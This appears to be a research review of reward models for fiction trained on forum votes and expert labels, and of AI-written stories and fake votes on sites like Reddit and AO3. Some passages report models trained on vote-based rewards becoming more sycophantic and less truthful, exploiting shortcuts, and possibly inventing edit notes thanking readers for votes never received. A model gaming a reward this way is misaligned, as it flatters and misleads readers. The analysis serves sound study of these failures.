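| 10 literature students | Short stories by people and by 12 language models | 23% |
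| 6 critics, editors and teachers | Film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron and GPT-4 | 13% |
| 7 literary professionals | Stories from *The New Yorker* and by three language models | 2% |

In the fifth dataset, ten crowd-workers rated more than a thousand stories. No dataset includes both experts and general readers, so the two groups may partly reflect differences between the texts. If critics nearly always prefer the *New Yorker* story, any feature that distinguishes *New Yorker* stories from chatbot ones will help predict their choices, whether or not they care about it. Only 13 experts came from outside the student group. The judgments of passages by MFA writers are better evidence that the groups differ, because both groups judged the same pairs.

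### Editors' lists and readers' votes

None of these readers were voting on a forum or choosing stories for publication, but CreativePreferences, the collection by Spangher and colleagues, includes both kinds of decision. Its fiction tasks cover upvotes and followers as well as magazine picks and awards.

For upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, stated criteria captured 57% of the text-trained model's advantage over guessing. For best-of lists chosen by editors, they captured 100%, so the text-trained model predicted the editors' choices no better than the criteria did.

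If the criteria-based and text-trained models both had an AUC of 0.55, the share would be 100%, although neither could predict the editors' choices much better than a coin toss. A high share therefore doesn't show that editors follow clear standards while crowds respond to something harder to describe. Spangher and colleagues note that curated selections are often the least predictable. An editor who picks from a longlist is choosing among stories that someone else already thought good, which probably makes the choices harder to predict. But Spangher and colleagues found no general tendency for less predictable tasks to have higher or lower shares, so weak signals alone don't explain the pattern.

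The comparison also can't show whether editors and voters agree, because the editors chose among published stories and the voters chose among replies to Reddit prompts. If editors consistently rewarded restraint and voters consistently rewarded punchlines, a language model could score both qualities from written descriptions. Stated criteria could then capture 100% of the signal for both groups even if they disagreed about every story.

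Academic papers provide a closer comparison, because the same paper can have reviewers' decisions, prizes and citations. Spangher and colleagues ranked criteria separately by how well they predicted citations and prizes. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.47, so the criteria that best predicted citations only partly matched those that best predicted prizes. Citations aren't much like upvotes on a story, so this is only weak evidence about fiction.

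A direct test for fiction would be fairly cheap. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid $7.50 per judgment. At that rate, three experts could judge 500 of LitBench's test pairs for $11,250, or a little more because the stories are longer. If the experts judged without seeing the scores, their choices would show how often they agree with the votes, with a model trained on the votes and with each other. The margin of error would be about four percentage points.

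### Reward models tested on expert labels

Several researchers have tested reward models against expert labels, though not models trained on story votes. WritingPreferenceBench, the test set in *Beyond Correctness*, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of machine-written texts, ranging from fiction and poetry to advertisements and product manuals. Its experts are professional annotators who passed a test in critiquing creative texts. The researchers removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors, then kept only pairs where at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale.

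Four conventional reward models, which give each text a single score, averaged 52.7%, close to guessing. General-purpose language models averaged 53.9%. Three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing, averaged about 65% across both languages. The paper instead compares the first two averages with 81.8%, the English result of the best generative model, the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1-Qwen2.5.

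The conventional models seem to be poor judges of writing, but their 52.7% average depends heavily on which four the researchers chose. One of them, AceMath, was built to assess mathematics, and its English results are identical to Skywork-Gemma's in all eight genres, which is almost certainly a copying error. Another, RM-Mistral, reached 62.6% in English, well above chance on 1,200 pairs.

Length may also have helped some models. The benchmark is supposed to match the two texts in each pair for length, but the lengths of the chosen English texts vary about three times as much as those of the rejected ones. A model could gain some accuracy by preferring unusually long texts.

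Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained a reward model for storytelling and tested it on 500 pairs judged by professional screenwriters. Each pair contained two continuations of the same story. The screenwriters knew the characters, the plot so far and the outline for the next part, and judged qualities such as coherence, consistency of character and dramatic impact.

The researchers started with more than 4,000 pairs of stories that had screenwriters' verdicts but no reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each pair twice, once in each order, and explained its verdict each time. The researchers selected about 1,400 pairs on which both verdicts matched the screenwriter's, and trained their model to imitate the explanations. They then used reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs, plus extra pairs on which several language models agreed, rewarding the model whenever its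 verdict matched the label.

| Model | Agreement with the screenwriters |
|---|---|
| Generative reward model, 32 billion parameters | 68.3% |
| Generative reward model, 7 billion parameters | 64.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, without special training | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training | 60.0% |
| Bradley–Terry model, 32 billion parameters | 54.1% |

With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about four points, so the Bradley–Terry result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The model's training labels may partly explain this. The main text describes the screenwriters' labels, but according to an appendix, the training data for both kinds of model came from language models such as Gemini and Claude. Those two agreed with the screenwriters on only 60% and 62% of the test pairs, so labels based on their outputs could contain many mistakes by the screenwriters' standards.

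The 68.3% figure is also hard to judge because the paper doesn't appear to report how often two screenwriters agree. It would be quite good if they agree on 75% of pairs, but would leave much room for improvement if they agree on 90%.

Explanations helped in this experiment, whereas Fein and colleagues found that they made predictions of Reddit votes worse. Perhaps screenwriters' choices depend more on reasons that people can state, which would fit the results for editors' lists in CreativePreferences. The difference could also come from training, because Fein and colleagues only taught their model to imitate explanations, while Li, Lei and colleagues also rewarded correct verdicts. Training both kinds of reward model on the same stories, once with votes and once with expert labels, would separate these possibilities. Reasoning alone clearly isn't enough, since on WritingPreferenceBench OpenAI's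 reasoning model o3 got 48.1% of the English pairs right, while the best judge, Doubao 1.5 Pro, got 68.7% without a special reasoning mode.

Professional edits are another source of expert labels. An editor's revision and the original draft form a preference pair, and the two usually tell the same story, so the popularity of the premise can't affect the label. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu used such edits to train the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM).

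WQRM was right 24.0% of the time on the best-of-four benchmark in *StoryAlign*, about the same as guessing, while GPT-4o was right 66.3% of the time. But that benchmark doesn't measure agreement with professional editors. Four language models ranked most of its stories, and people checked the result or decided the cases in which the models strongly disagreed. A reward model that had learned an editor's dislike of chatbot prose could easily disagree with labels that chatbots helped to produce.

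WQRM was right 31.1% of the time when the stories differed mainly in fluency, but only 16.6% of the time when they differed mainly in coherence, which is worse than guessing. A model trained on edits may learn much more about sentences than about plots, because both versions in a training pair usually have the same plot.

### Should experts be the standard?

One argument for expert labels is that experts agree with each other more than general readers do. In the experiment with MFA writers, κ was between 0.41 and 0.67 for experts judging writing quality and no higher than 0.12 for the 516 general readers. An individual expert's choice therefore predicts other experts' choices much better than a general reader's choice predicts those of other general readers.

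This is a good argument against asking one crowd-worker, but a weaker one against votes, which combine many readers. If judges are independent, a standard formula gives the reliability of $n$ of them together:

$$R_n = \frac{n\kappa}{1 + (n-1)\kappa}$$

Three experts with a κ of 0.41 have a combined reliability of 0.68. About 24 general readers with a κ of 0.08 would be needed to match that. Many Reddit stories have more voters than this, although visible scores make the votes less independent. A crowd can thus produce a stable verdict even if its members rarely agree, but that verdict may not be the one a developer wants.

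Cost also favours votes. Paying three experts to judge all 43,827 of LitBench's training pairs at $7.50 per judgment would cost nearly $1 million.

Experts also disagree with each other. Two of the MFA writers would choose differently in about 23% of the pairs with a prompted machine passage. Part of their agreement came from a shared preference for human prose, so they might agree less when comparing two competent human stories. Fein and colleagues cite psychological research in which expert writers largely agreed when ranking poetry and prose, and a study that found very similar reading lists across MFA programmes. They treat both as evidence that people's tastes in creative work converge. But experts may also agree because studying the same books taught them the same preferences, which other equally serious readers may not share.

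These studies also use "expert" for quite different people. The MFA writers were 25 to 35 years old and lived in the United States. The screenwriters judged whether a scene followed an outline. The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench trained on a common scoring guide, which would make them agree more whatever their own tastes. None of the studies shows whether these groups would agree with each other.

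The objection about audience is more serious. People who post on r/WritingPrompts want to please its readers, who often upvote a story for a good joke. An editor at a literary magazine might reject the same story and be right for that magazine. In a tool for forum writers, closer agreement with editors isn't obviously an improvement.

Expert labels are more useful for training a language model to write. A reader may not mind a cliché in one story and may still upvote it. But if a reward model learns not to penalize clichés, a language model trained with it can use them in every story, and readers who accepted one may well object to the repetition. Votes on separate stories can't reveal this problem because each voter judges only one story at a time. Experts who have read a lot of similar work are more likely to notice such habits early.

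Mixing expert labels and votes in one training set would make opposite preferences partly cancel out, as they do when communities with opposite tastes are pooled. Training a separate model on each avoids this. A developer could use the expert-trained model to discard stories with obvious faults and the vote-trained model to rank the rest, and could change how much weight each model gets for a different audience without retraining either.

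## Do vote-trained models work on machine-written stories?

Developers who train reward models on forum votes usually want to use them on stories written by language models, but the training pairs contain almost no such stories. LitBench's training stories, for example, all date from before 2023, and very few people were posting chatbot fiction before then.

Machine-written stories also have different faults from the losing stories in LitBench. Recent language models rarely produce the confusing narratives and odd wording found in those stories, and trained readers instead criticize machine-written stories for clichés and over-explanation. If a reward model has learned to score confusing prose lower, its scores for machine-written stories will therefore depend more on whatever else it learned from the votes, including irrelevant features.

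Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning add to the problem because both favour the highest-scoring texts, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

### The best and worst of 64 stories

Fein and colleagues tested LitBench's 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model on machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the model scored them. For each prompt, 10 to 13 crowd-workers compared the highest-scoring story with the lowest-scoring one. The 46 workers came from the United States and Britain and judged about ten pairs each.

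They chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41% of the time. The other 2% were presumably ties. Leaving those out, the top story won 58% of the judgments. The margin of error is at least four or five points, and probably more because there were only 40 pairs. The model's scores seem to be only weakly related to what people like in machine-written stories.

The same kind of model matched 78% of the votes on human stories, but that figure isn't directly comparable to the 57%. Each vote total combines many readers' choices, while the 57% is based on individual choices, and individual readers of fiction often disagree. If every reader had a 58% chance of choosing the top story, a majority of 11 readers would choose it about 70% of the time. Some of the apparent drop from 78% to 57% therefore comes from comparing the model with individual readers instead of groups.

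However, comparing extremes makes the test easier. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 stories are about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two stories picked at random. If the log-odds that a reader chooses the higher-scoring story are also proportional to the gap in scores, a 58% win rate for the highest-scoring story over the lowest implies a win rate of about 52% for the higher-scoring story in a random pair.

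A developer using best-of-64 selection mostly wants to know how the top story compares with an average one. That gap is half the gap between the extremes, so the same calculation gives about 54%. The real relationship may be less regular, but the benefit for an individual reader is probably small.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance in this test, although it had matched 73% of the votes on human stories. This is some evidence that training on votes teaches a model something that carries over to machine writing. But the comparison favours the LitBench model, because its scores determined which stories people compared. A fairer test would evaluate each model on the stories it scored highest and lowest, where Claude might have done better.

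The stories came from two language models, which creates another uncertainty. If the reward model mostly scored GPT-4.1's stories higher than GPT-4o's, and readers also preferred them, it may have been detecting which model wrote a story rather than how good the story was. That would help a developer choose between language models, but not among stories from the same model.

### When human and machine stories compete

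A reward model may also have to compare machine stories with human ones, for instance when a developer mixes both in a training set. *StoryAlign* tests this with StoryRMB, a best-of-four benchmark with 1,133 prompts.

The eight existing reward models in the published results did poorly. The best, ArmoRM, was right 49.7% of the time, and four of the eight scored below the 25% expected from guessing. General-purpose language models did better as judges, with GPT-4o at 66.3% and Grok 3 at 62.4%. None of the eight was a LitBench model, so the results don't show how well a model trained on story votes would do on this test.

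In part of the benchmark, the chosen story is human and the rejected ones are machine-written. Existing models did much worse on this part than on the part with only machine stories. The researchers conclude that reward models tend to favour machine writing and may therefore be unable to guide language models towards human-like stories. However, this result depends on labelling the human story as the better one. The human stories come from r/WritingPrompts, whose writers are mostly amateurs, and some readers may prefer a polished machine story, but the benchmark marks a model wrong for making the same choice.

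The researchers' own model, StoryReward, reached 75.0%. Human stories were available for only about 250 prompts, so a model could score about 78% without ever choosing a human story. The overall figure therefore mainly measures how well a model chooses among machine stories. StoryReward also did better than the existing models when the chosen story was human, but its training may partly explain this. Some of its training pairs prefer a human original to a machine rewrite, which could teach a model to recognise machine prose.

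These results are weak evidence about the value of votes, because readers' behaviour decided so few of StoryReward's training pairs. The choice of base model mattered much more. Training on the same data raised the Qwen3-8B version from 53.5% to 75.0% and the Llama 3.1 version from 24.3% to 61.4%, which is still below GPT-4o.

The CreativePreferences experiment tests more directly how vote-trained models rank a mixture of human and machine stories. Spangher and colleagues had three fairly small language models write six stories each for 402 prompts, which produced 7,236 stories. Each of the six came from instructions asking for a different style. One set asked the model to write like a Reddit user replying on a phone, and another asked for polished literary prose. The researchers then added the human stories for each prompt and had the text-trained and criteria-based models rank all the stories.

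One of the three writers was a Llama model from the same family as the text-trained model, so the text-trained model might have favoured its stories. Without that writer's stories, only about a quarter of the rest were human, but the text-trained model put a human story first for 55% of prompts and the criteria-based model did so for 74%. Neither result shows the preference for machine writing that *StoryAlign* describes. But the machine writers here had between 14 and 15 billion parameters, and human stories may rank first less often against those of a leading model.

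The text-trained model's first choices favored human stories, but its scores overall barely separated human from machine stories. Its AUC was 0.53, slightly better than guessing. Human stories probably varied more in score, with more at the top and more at the bottom. If so, a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring texts would keep many human ones, even though the model scores ordinary human and machine stories about the same.

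The text-trained and criteria-based models agreed on the best story for 25% of prompts, well above the about 6% expected by chance.

No readers judged the stories, but Spangher and colleagues argue from the rankings that choosing stories by stated criteria loses some of what the text-trained model has learned about taste, while choosing by the text-trained model loses less of what the criteria measure. In their main text, the text-trained model's top-ranked story is at a percentile of about 0.7 in the criteria-based model's ranking, while the criteria-based model's top-ranked story is at about 0.6 in the text-trained model's ranking.

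The appendix gives more exact figures of 0.71 and 0.69 averaged over stories, jokes and mathematics answers, and 0.74 and 0.71 for stories alone. In a smaller set of 150 prompts, the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. The argument may be right, but a gap of two or three percentile points is weak support for it.

### Choosing among stories from one model

In ordinary best-of-n selection, one language model writes all the candidates for a given prompt. They can be so similar that a reward model has little basis for ranking them. Spangher and colleagues found this in an earlier experiment in which one model wrote 16 stories per prompt. A third of their criteria gave every machine story the same score, which never happened with human texts.

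The researchers also compared two models trained independently on text. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.89 across prompts, but only 0.21 among the 16 stories for a single prompt. Some of the agreement across prompts may have come from the prompts rather than the stories, but 0.21 is still very low for two models with the same task. The researchers concluded that the models were ranking noise, so they varied the writers and instructions in the later experiment.

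A simple formula shows what this means for best-of-n selection. Suppose the reward model's scores and readers' true liking both follow normal distributions, with a correlation of $\rho$ among the candidates. If the top score among $n$ stories is on average $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean, then

$$\text{expected gain in liking} = \rho \, m_n$$

also in standard deviations.

| Stories generated | Average top score | Gain if ρ = 0.2 | Gain if ρ = 0.5 |
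|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.47 | 1.17 |

Generating 64 stories with a correlation of 0.2 gives less improvement than generating four with a correlation of 0.5, so a better reward model helps much more than a larger pool. The formula also assumes that the correlation is the same at the top of the range, and it will overestimate the improvement if the highest scores go to stories with some irrelevant feature.

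The best-of-16 test in *StoryAlign* suggests that the differences within a pool aren't all noise. The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two people independently ranked the 16, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. Each reward model then picked a story, and in each comparison of two models, the one whose pick people had ranked higher won.

StoryReward picked the worse story in fewer than 30% of these comparisons. If two models chose at random, each would lose about 47% of the time, and they would pick the same story in the remaining 6%. StoryReward did clearly better than its rivals, but some of them had scored below chance on the benchmark, so beating them may not have been difficult. A comparison with a randomly chosen story would have shown more directly how much a developer gains by using StoryReward.

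Most of StoryReward's training pairs compare one machine story with another, the same kind of comparison it makes in best-of-n selection. A vote-trained model has not been trained on such pairs. One plausible remedy is to follow WorldPM's two-stage approach and use readers' choices between machine stories in the second stage.

Low agreement within a pool is also a problem for reinforcement learning. In a common method called GRPO, a language model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Li and colleagues, in *Rewarding Creativity*, give the standard version, in which each answer's "advantage" is

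$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. Dividing by the standard deviation means that four stories with scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 have exactly the same advantages as four with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the small differences are noise, the method amplifies them. *Rewarding Creativity* and Li and colleagues' *EnGRICH* both leave out the division when training their own reward models.

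### Training chatbots on Reddit scores

Fein and colleagues suggest using a strong reward model to improve story writing but didn't use theirs to train a writing model. Spangher and colleagues also left reinforcement learning to future work. The closest test of optimising for Reddit votes used conversations instead of stories. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities, then trained six language models to produce replies that it scored highly.

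They labelled a reply successful if it scored at least 40% as high as the comment it answered, so a reply to a 100-point comment needed 40 points. This partly adjusts for audience size, but not for how early a reply appeared. The reward model was given the original post, the comment being answered and some competing replies, and reached an AUC of 0.750.

Scott and Roberts then built a second version that also received the name of the subreddit and the date and time of posting. Its AUC was higher, at 0.772. When they used each version to train two small language models, however, the more accurate one often gave worse results:

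| Language model and measure | Before training | Reward without subreddit and time | Reward with subreddit and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B: recognising humour (higher is better) | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 |
| Falcon 1B: toxic language (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Falcon 1B: sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 |
| Pythia 1B: recognising humour (higher is better) | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
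| Pythia 1B: toxic language (lower is better) | 0.071 | 0.053 | −0.018 |
| Pythia 1B: sycophancy (lower is better) | −0.002 | −0.012 | −0.015 |

The harm is clear for Falcon, but the results for Pythia are mixed. Its sycophancy score improved slightly. So did its toxicity score, but the reported value is negative, which makes little sense and may be a typo. A measure of stereotyping improved under both rewards, but more under the one without the extra information.

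Scott and Roberts attribute the harm to shortcut learning. The subreddit and posting time help predict votes, so the reward model can rely on them and learn less about what makes a good reply. This extra information doesn't help when a language model trains on that reward, because the language model can change only its words. The training conversations may have made this worse. They were ordinary chats with no subreddit or posting time, so the reward model was probably scoring inputs unlike those it had learned from.

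This matters for stories because timing alone predicts votes on r/WritingPrompts better than the text-trained model does. Adding posting time to a story reward model would probably make it more accurate, but not a better guide for a writer. Two small models show that a reward model can get better at predicting votes while getting worse at training a language model, but they aren't enough to establish a general rule.

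The main experiment used the version without subreddit and time on all six language models, which had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. Scott and Roberts trained one copy of each model on ordinary chat prompts and another on Reddit conversations. Every copy got better at recognising humour, but the highest score was only 0.535, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Toxic language decreased in five of the six models trained on chat prompts. Among those trained on Reddit conversations, it decreased in three and increased in three.

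According to the paper, training on Reddit votes consistently made the models less truthful. Its results support this for chat prompts, where all six models got worse on a test of common misconceptions. With Reddit conversations, the two Falcon models and the Llama model got worse, but the three Pythia models improved. The two smaller Pythia models finished with almost identical scores, −5.435 and −5.436, although one is about 14 times the size of the other. They may have ended up giving very similar, perhaps empty, answers.

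Even so, the results with chat prompts suggest that the reward itself can discourage accuracy, since those copies never trained on Reddit text. Lower accuracy matters less for fiction, which doesn't have to be true. The equivalent problem for stories would be that votes don't reward a quality readers value, such as an ending they appreciate only after thinking about it.

### What optimisation does to stories

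Training a model to write stories can badly narrow its writing, as an experiment with a different kind of reward shows. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories for r/WritingPrompts prompts. Instead of using votes for the main reward, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compare each story with a human one, and rewarded the model if its story won.

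The model won more often after training, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of the human stories. These labels are the judgments of a single language model, GPT-5.5. The judge compared only one pair at a time, so it could not detect a mood repeated across many stories.

Damani and colleagues tried several strengths of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Even the strongest left the stories less similar to human ones than their own method did, and it also limited the improvement in win rate. They argue that the penalty works on individual tokens, while mood and plot are properties of the whole story. A story can be ominous throughout without many unlikely words.

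Their alternative adds a second model, a discriminator, that learns to tell human stories from machine ones. The reward becomes

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{the judge picks the model's story}] \times D$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the chance that the story is human. A story that loses earns 0. A winning story with $D = 0.6$ earns 0.6, and one with $D = 0.1$ earns only 0.1. If ominous stories become suspiciously common, the discriminator learns to recognise them as machine-written, and their reward falls.

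The discriminator's input was a summary of each story's plot, style and tone. When given the full text instead, it relied heavily on length, and the stories' length fluctuated during training. With summaries, the method raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by GPT-5.5, and kept the stories about as varied as human ones. Training on the judge's verdicts alone gave a slightly higher win rate but far less variety.

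Votes did have a small role in this experiment. Damani and colleagues used comment scores to select the 25,000 human stories in the training set. This may be safer than training a reward model on votes, because a story that got its votes by luck becomes one example among thousands, and the language model can't get a higher reward by exaggerating whatever made that story popular.

Two projects have come closer to training with a reward for writing quality that people helped to define. *Rewarding Creativity* used the reward model learned partly from screenwriters to train a 72-billion-parameter story-writing model. The paper reports that the model's stories were significantly better than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. This shows that optimising for a learned story reward can work, but the labels didn't come from votes, so it doesn't show that the same approach would work with votes.

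*EnGRICH* did use votes, since its reward model was trained partly on LitBench. Li and colleagues then used the reward model to train a 4-billion-parameter language model for 100 steps on general prompts. The language model's score on what appears to be the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 15.2 to 21.4, compared with 19.2 when the reward model had learned only from correct verdicts. But GPT-5.5 judged the responses, and LitBench was mixed with data on mathematics, code, safety and general chat, so the improvement can't be credited to story votes.

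If a developer trained a language model directly on r/WritingPrompts votes, the model might learn to add edit notes like those in successful stories, thanking readers for votes it never received. Deleting those notes from the data before training would prevent this. The model could also add short paragraphs, blank lines and dialogue without improving the story. To check for this, the developer could count these features before and after training, then ask readers to compare the new stories with the old ones without seeing the reward model's scores.

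## AI-written stories and false votes in the communities

Machine-written stories also reach reward models through community votes. People post chatbot fiction on the same sites as human writers and readers vote on it, so anyone who later collects those votes gets both kinds of story. Some of the votes don't come from readers.

### How much of the fiction is machine-written

Of r/WritingPrompts, r/nosleep, r/HFY, Royal Road and AO3, only r/nosleep seems to have a published estimate from an AI-text detector. In *174% Increase in AI Content in Popular Writing Subreddits*, Gillham (2024) ran the detector sold by his company, Originality.ai, on posts of at least 100 words. It flagged 4.2% of r/nosleep posts from 2020, 2.7% from 2021, 15.1% from 2023 and 41.4% from early 2024. The 174% in the title is the increase from 2023 to early 2024.

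Gillham acknowledges that he had little data for 2024, and the article gives no sample size or error rate. But hardly anybody was posting AI fiction in 2020 or 2021, so most of the posts flagged in those years were probably written by people. The article reports that the flagged share rose about six points in 2022, to roughly 9%, although ChatGPT only came out at the end of that November. The detector may therefore wrongly flag roughly 3% to 9% of human stories on r/nosleep.

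If $f$ is the share of stories flagged, $e$ is the share of human stories flagged by mistake, and the detector catches every AI story, then

$$\text{true AI share} = \frac{f - e}{1 - e}$$

For 2023 this gives an AI-written share of between 7% and 13%, or more if the detector misses some AI stories. The 2024 figure is harder to believe because the flagged share also jumped from 1.1% to 10.9% on r/Fantasy, where people mostly discuss books. A small sample or a change to the detector could explain part of both rises.

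The detector also flagged 30% of r/nosleep's top posts of all time. The community was already active in 2014, so either recent AI stories made up nearly a third of the top posts by early 2024, or the detector often misclassifies popular human-written stories as AI-written. The second explanation seems more likely. If so, the detector would be a poor filter for vote data because it would remove many of the stories readers liked best.

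The only count of AI use on AO3 depends on authors disclosing it. Fansplaining's *Heated Rivalry is at the Center of Fanfic’s AI Reckoning* reports that just over 10,000 of the archive's 17 million works, or about 0.06%, carry a "Created Using Generative AI" tag. Most of the archive probably predates ChatGPT, so the share among new works must be higher. But AO3 grew by roughly two million works between September 2025 and the summer of 2026, and even if every tagged work dated from those months, only 0.5% of the additions would carry the tag.

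Many authors don't use the tag. In June 2026, anonymous fans of the television series *Heated Rivalry* published a list of 38 works whose web code contained fragments left over from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The fragments survive only if an author copies text straight from Claude into AO3's editor, so the method misses text from other chatbots and anything pasted into another document first. It also can't show how much of a story Claude wrote. One work had two fragments and another had 402. The fans didn't sample at random, so the 38 works prove that undisclosed use happens but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

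There seems to be no published estimate of how many stories on r/WritingPrompts, r/HFY or Royal Road are AI-written. In *How to Identify AI-Written Web Fiction*, a web fiction reviewer who writes as recordcrash describes being fooled by several AI serials and once opening two new stories in a row that both turned out to be machine-written. This is one reader's judgment, based on how the prose sounds.

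Figures from outside these communities are higher. According to *StoryScope* (2026), the detector Pangram flagged nearly 20% of about 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated. These novelists hope to earn money, unlike most people who post on AO3 or r/WritingPrompts, so the share of AI-generated stories on those sites may be lower.

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found that more than a third of 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations involved generating fiction, including fan fiction. They don't know how much of it users posted, and they think many users only read it themselves.

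### What the sites allow

AO3's terms of service don't prohibit AI-written works that otherwise qualify as fanworks, according to *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, a statement by the Organization for Transformative Works, the non-profit that runs the site. Posting many in a short time may still break the rules against spam. In Columbia News Service's *Fanfiction Authors Say AI Comments Undermine Vital Reader–Writer Connections* (2025), the organisation's secretary gives a practical reason for having no ban: nobody can establish that a work is AI-written unless its author admits it. According to its *Terms of Service FAQ*, AO3 doesn't check works before they appear or remove them for poor quality. Readers who want to avoid AI stories have to filter out the AI tag and rely on authors to use it.

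Royal Road asks authors to label stories made with AI. Its policy, as quoted in the Scribble Hub forum thread *Update content warnings to include AI usage*, distinguishes "AI-Assisted" stories, where the author used a tool for editing or proofreading, from "AI-Generated" ones, where the author prompted a tool and edited the result. In an older copy of the policy, which appears in the Sufficient Velocity forum thread *Proposing a ban on AI-generated content*, Royal Road asks authors to use the "AI-Assisted" label if they have AI proofread every sentence. Like AO3's tag, the labels depend on authors' honesty, but they would let a researcher separate admitted AI serials from the rest.

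On Reddit, each community's moderators decide whether to allow AI-written stories. AIhub's *Dataset reveals how Reddit communities are adapting to AI* (2025) reports that larger communities are significantly more likely to have rules about AI, and the three story communities include some of the largest on the site. r/HFY has partnered with Pangram to help automate the detection of AI writing, according to Pangram's *How to Detect AI on Reddit*.

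Rules against AI content don't guarantee that a community's data is free of it. In *There Has To Be a Lot That We’re Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed 15 moderators of Reddit communities that restrict AI content. The moderators worried about quality, the effect on how members treat each other, and the work of enforcing the rules. The remark in the study's title suggests that at least one moderator expected to miss much of the AI text.

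A ban also changes which AI stories are left in the data, because moderators will tend to remove the obvious ones. The AI stories that stay up and collect votes are mostly those that read like human writing. Researchers who use these votes should record when each community adopted its ban, since the mix of stories may change on that date.

### What a 10% share does to the pairs

Suppose 10% of the stories on a forum are machine-written and a researcher draws 1,000 pairs at random. Humans wrote both stories in 810 pairs ($0.9^2 = 81\%$). Of the other 190 pairs (19%), 180 contain one machine-written story and 10 contain two.

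The effect on a reward model depends on how readers vote in the 180 mixed pairs. The last column of the table gives the score difference between machine and human style that a Bradley–Terry model would learn from those pairs alone, if it could distinguish the two styles.

| How readers treat the machine stories | Machine story chosen | Machine story rejected | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
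| They can't tell, and like both kinds equally | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| They like the polish and choose it 70% of the time | 126 | 54 | +0.85 |
| They suspect half of them and always vote those down | 45 | 135 | −1.10 |

With the same share of AI stories in its training data, a reward model can learn either to favour chatbot prose or to penalise it. Researchers can't tell which it has learned without knowing which stories are machine-written.

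The labelling rules change these numbers too. If AI stories are half as likely as human ones to reach LitBench's minimum of 10 upvotes, they make up about 5% of the stories that qualify, and only about 10% of random pairs contain one. In StoryER, unpopular AI stories would stay in the data, and nearly all of them would be labelled as the rejected story in a pair.

A chatbot can answer a prompt within a minute, so AI stories will often be the first in a thread and gain votes from the head start. In a dataset built from raw votes, that makes them more likely to be chosen. Under LitBench's later-wins rule, a story posted first can only be the rejected one. The same AI story could be chosen in one dataset and rejected in the other solely because of how quickly somebody posted it.

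AI serials start competently and become repetitive later, according to recordcrash, who used to read three chapters of a new story before deciding whether to continue and complains that this test no longer works. If other readers decide the same way, AI serials on Royal Road may gain followers from good openings and keep many of them after the quality falls.

### Suspicion and crowding

Voters may also punish a story because they think a machine wrote it. The writing platform Ellipsus surveyed more than 5,000 people, and Fansplaining reports that 97.8% of them actively avoid content they suspect is AI-generated. Ellipsus markets itself as opposed to AI, so its respondents were probably more hostile to AI writing than readers in general. But even a much smaller group could determine which of two closely scored stories ranks higher on r/WritingPrompts, where a few downvotes are enough.

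Readers also suspect human writers of using AI. Fans have treated fast updates, the number 47 and the name "Marcus" as signs of Claude, and nearly half of Ellipsus's respondents worried that readers would mistake their work for AI. If readers vote down whatever resembles chatbot prose, a reward model trained on those votes will learn to score such prose lower, whoever wrote it. That might be desirable in a model meant to improve a chatbot's style, but it would be unfair to human writers if a magazine or contest used it to sort submissions.

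Some of the accusations are automated. Fanlore's *AI generated* describes a bot that commented on thousands of AO3 works in 2023, telling writers that a detector had flagged their work. Columbia News Service interviewed a writer whose first story in a year drew a comment accusing her of losing her passion for it "from the last few chapters", although the story was new and short. She suspected a bot. AO3 has since tightened its limits on commenting, but anyone who converts reader comments into ratings, as Chen and colleagues did for StoryER, would have to remove such comments first.

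Several popular *Heated Rivalry* authors hid or deleted stories after harassment or accusations of using AI. Some had used it, and others may not have. A researcher who downloads the archive afterwards will miss some of its most-read stories.

Large numbers of AI stories can also distort votes between human stories. Each new work pushes others down a list sorted by date, so a human story posted during a busy week gets less exposure than an equally good one posted in a quiet week. E-book sales give some idea of how readers respond. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), a study of 14,419 self-published novels, books with more than 25% AI text made up a large share of the catalogue but a smaller share of sales. Buyers seem to avoid many of these books, or never find them, but the books still take up space in the listings.

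### Kudos that no reader left

Fake approval was a problem on AO3 before ChatGPT. According to Fanlore's *Kudos Bot*, authors began reporting sudden surges in guest kudos in the first week of October 2021. Some works received more than 100 almost at once. One author gained over 300 on each of two stories within 24 hours, though neither had been updated for weeks and their hits barely rose. Some works had more kudos than hits. Reports continued into 2022 and became rarer in 2023 and 2024, and nobody established who or what was responsible.

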